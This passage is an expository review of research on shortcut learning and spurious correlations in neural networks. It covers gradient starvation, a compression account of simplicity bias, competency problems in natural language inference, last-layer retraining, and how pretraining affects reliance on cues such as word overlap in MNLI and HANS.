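Pezeshki and colleagues tried to prevent starvation by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖ŷ‖² to the loss, where ŷ contains the network's logits and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages the network from becoming very confident from one feature, which leaves a gradient for learning others. On celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, it raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

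On a version of Colored MNIST whose test set reverses the link between colour and label, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, but Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings on the test data. Colour was also the better predictor in training, right about 85% of the time against 75% for the digit's shape, so a network could rely on it without preferring simple rules. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour, but it also learned the shape and was less confident when it had only the colour.

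They compare the problem to learning chess from a book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess. They attribute the harm to this failure to learn chess rather than to the arrows themselves. When the test data have the same arrows, starvation can help by keeping the network from fitting weaker features that are only noise.

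### The shortest description of the labels

Gradient starvation describes what happens during training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead ask which rule a network should end up with for a given amount of data. They treat learning as compression. Someone who wants to send the labels of a dataset to a person who already has the inputs can first send a rule and then correct its errors. For N examples, the total cost in bits is

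L(rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

The first term is the length of the rule. The second is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. A network that minimises the total will learn a short rule when data are scarce, and a longer one only when its better predictions save enough bits to offset its extra length.

As an invented example, suppose two labels are equally common. A cue rule takes 20 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, leaving 0.469 bits of uncertainty per label. The real rule takes 5,000 bits and is right 99% of the time, leaving 0.081 bits.

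| Training examples | Total for the cue rule | Total for the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 489 bits | 5,081 bits |
| 12,800 | about 6,020 bits | about 6,040 bits |
| 100,000 | about 46,900 bits | about 13,100 bits |

The real rule saves 0.388 bits per example, which makes up for its extra 4,980 bits after about 12,800 examples. If the cue were right 98% of the time, the saving would be much smaller and the real rule would need about 82,000 examples. If the cue were right 99% of the time, the real rule would never become the shorter description, however much data of the same kind the researchers collected.

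Without any cue, the alternative to the real rule would be to send each label directly, using one bit per label, and the real rule would make the total message shorter after about 5,400 examples. A training set of 10,000 examples would therefore be large enough for learning the real rule when the cue is absent, but not when it is present. This may be why Shah and colleagues' networks could learn the complex features alone but not alongside a noisy simple one.

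To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether coloured digits were below five. In one set of images, shape determined the label and colour predicted it correctly 75% of the time. The network relied on colour when it had little data and on shape when it had more. In this situation more data helps, and less of it is needed if it comes from varied sources that make colour less predictive.

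In another dataset, more training data did harm. The shape indicated the correct label only 85% of the time, and the label that each colour indicated varied between two groups of images. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 50 patterns belonging to its group, so a network that memorised the patterns could determine which label the colour indicated. The network relied on the shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns when trained on much more. The patterns would be useless on images from a new group.

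Across many such settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually. The account is partly circular, because Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from how much data a network needs to learn it. But they measured each feature separately and then predicted what a network would do given all of them, so the prediction could have failed. They tested only small networks on simple images, where each candidate rule uses different features.

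### Distrusting easy solutions

If networks favour simple rules, a researcher might treat an easy solution to a hard problem as a warning. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) argues that tasks such as object recognition took evolution millions of years and engineers decades to solve, so a trivial rule that seems to solve them will probably fail on other data. It suggests comparing a very small network with a large one. If the small network does almost as well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

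Researchers planted a texture for each class in a set of 200 kinds of photographs. A network with one convolutional layer scored 70.1% on these photographs and 8.5% on the ordinary ones, so the planted texture was easy to detect. A larger network scored 88.0% and 41.4%. On coloured digits, the small network scored 97.0% and the large one 99.9%. But the small network also scored 90.8% on plain grey digits, which had no planted cue, so a high score from a small network may only mean that the task is easy.

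Like the other weak-learner methods, the one from Dagaev and colleagues gives less weight to training images that a small network classifies correctly. They tested it on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, with a small coloured line or faint noise added to 30% of the images. Using the small network's weights to tell whether an image had the line was correct 92% of the time. Using a full-size network's weights was correct 70% of the time, the same as always answering that there is no line. The method helped less with pairs that were easy to tell apart, probably because the small network had learned some of the intended features. Dagaev and colleagues say that no simple procedure guarantees the right size for the small network.

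However, many simple rules are valid, such as answering "How many" questions with a number. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which links between a feature and a label are spurious.

### Which cues count as spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive film review, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. In symbols, p(y | x_i) should be uniform over labels y for every word x_i.

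In one model of biased writing, writers draw examples from an ideal collection but reject some of them. If there are two labels and a writer rejects a fraction r of the examples that pair a certain word with one label, an example containing that word has the other label with probability 1 / (2 − r), which is two thirds when r = 0.5. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more in the same way does not change the bias.

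More data does make small biases easier to detect. To test a word that occurs n times, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the share of its occurrences with a given label and p₀ is the share expected without bias, one third in SNLI. A word that goes with one label 40% of the time gives a z of 1.4 after 100 occurrences and 14 after 10,000. With a threshold of about 5, strict enough for testing 28,000 words at once, they found far more biased words than earlier counts had suggested, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near".

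A model trained on SNLI had learned these links. When Gardner and colleagues gave it only a single word, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the most biased words than for the least biased. One-word inputs are unlike anything in the dataset, so the same words may have less influence in a full sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost any collection of sentences, even an unbiased one, breaks this rule. The argument uses a small grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was delicious." "Pizza" may predict praise because reviewers happen to like pizza, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment. "Delicious" does affect the sentiment. If reviewers negate 10% of their sentences whatever their opinion, and praise and criticism are equally common, "delicious" goes with praise 90% of the time. It would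 carry no information about sentiment only if reviewers negated exactly half of their sentences.

In that perfectly balanced case, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment of every sentence. Word counts therefore cannot show whether a word matters to the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which links are harmful, and should worry most about words that predict the label but could be replaced without changing it. Gardner and colleagues' rule may still be a reasonable aim for a test set meant to measure understanding, but it goes too far as a definition of what a model should ignore.

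According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation correlates with the contradiction label in crowdsourced data but not in more natural text, yet a model still needs it to label a sentence correctly. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The second is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would change that label to the one in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while "not" and word overlap are often necessary but rarely sufficient.

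Balancing the data works differently for irrelevant cues than for cues such as word overlap. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant cue. A model trained on balanced examples with "!!" did about equally well on examples without it. But a model trained only on pairs with high word overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" does not help a model infer that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

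This also explains why a cue can remain easy to find in a model's features after product-of-experts training. A model has to represent "not" to understand "not good". When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from a model's features, its accuracy fell sharply on the examples that most needed that information, while removing information about "!!" did little harm.

RoBERTa-large recognised non-entailment in 56.2% of the HANS pairs, but in 93.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. Much of the failure on HANS must therefore come from its unusual sentence structures and not from word overlap alone.

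### Features that a network learns but does not use

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that the network often does learn the intended feature. Starvation would be hard to repair if it never did. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on the original scenes and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background with the lowest score.

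| Training images | Original scenes | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last model was trained without images of birds in the wrong setting and failed on most such images, but it recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Its earlier training on ImageNet had probably taught it a lot about birds.

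Kirichenko and colleagues then repeated the experiment with digits stacked on other pictures, using networks without pretraining. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of stacked images, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. But a linear classifier trained on the networks' internal features could recover the lower picture when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, though not reliably when it was a car or truck, where the gap in difficulty was largest. When the digit predicted the label 99% or 95% of the time, the classifier succeeded in all three cases.

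They therefore keep the trained network and retrain only its last layer, which sets how much each internal feature counts, on a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. This is quick, but collecting those examples requires knowing the cue. *Belief-Sim* (2026) reports a loosely related result for language models on a misinformation task. Removing a shortcut feature changed 11% of one model's answers after full fine-tuning, and none when only the output layer had been trained. This comparison does not show what retraining on balanced data would do.

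### Pretraining and a few counterexamples

Pretraining might also change which rule training favours. Marty and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a pretrained network already contains part of the real rule. If the real rule needed only 500 further bits in the illustration above, training would favour it after about 1,200 examples instead of 12,800.

For *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained five natural language inference models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. They averaged the scores over five runs.

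| Model | Text used for pretraining | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Pretraining helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, so the gains still depended on having those examples in the training data. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in MNLI that are not entailed even though every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261 exceptions to the overlap heuristic, so the two groups must have counted differently.) Tu and colleagues gradually removed the non-entailed pairs with the most overlap. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, while removing the same number of pairs at random had no such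 effect.

The models also learned these examples late. Accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when MNLI accuracy levels off may therefore produce a model that relies on the cue more than it would after further training.

Some exceptions are harder to learn than others. Pretraining brought almost no improvement on PAWS, which tests whether two questions with the same words mean the same thing, even though the training data contained 247 similar counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on 11,990 examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. This fits the compression account, since the sentences in PAWS are longer and more complicated and probably require a longer rule.

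### How far the artificial results carry over

The best evidence comes from natural language inference, where Tu and colleagues changed real training data and observed the effect. The compression account suggests why a large dataset was not enough. McCoy and colleagues found that the overlap heuristic applies to only 2,419 MNLI training pairs and is right on 89% of them. If a proper reading of the syntax were right on 99%, it would save only about 1,000 bits over the whole dataset. These labels would therefore do little to make a network learn English syntax from scratch, though a pretrained network might need only a small adjustment. But unlike in Shah and colleagues' experiments, the cues and the intended features were not equally predictive in the training data, and "not" and word overlap are part of the meaning in a way that a stacked digit is not.

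In the closest comparison from visual question answering, Agrawal and colleagues found that the image helped with "what sport" questions but not with "how many" questions, although the cues in the question wording were about equally strong. The image evidence was probably easier to use for recognising a sport than for counting. But a model that can't count has no better rule available than answering "2", so that answer is weak evidence that training favours simple rules.

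Video seems to fit the idea of availability well, since the setting often fills most of the frame throughout the clip, while the movement is small and brief. The results with people covered up or pasted onto other backgrounds are consistent with this. But Shah, Hermann, Marty and their colleagues worked with still images and lists of numbers. To test the explanation on video, researchers would have to make the setting and the movement equally predictive and vary only how easy each is to extract.

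All these accounts also concern networks trained on labelled examples of the task. The language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested relied on some of MNLI's cues without such training. Simplicity may have influenced what the models learned from other text, but neither the starvation experiments nor those with coloured digits tested this.
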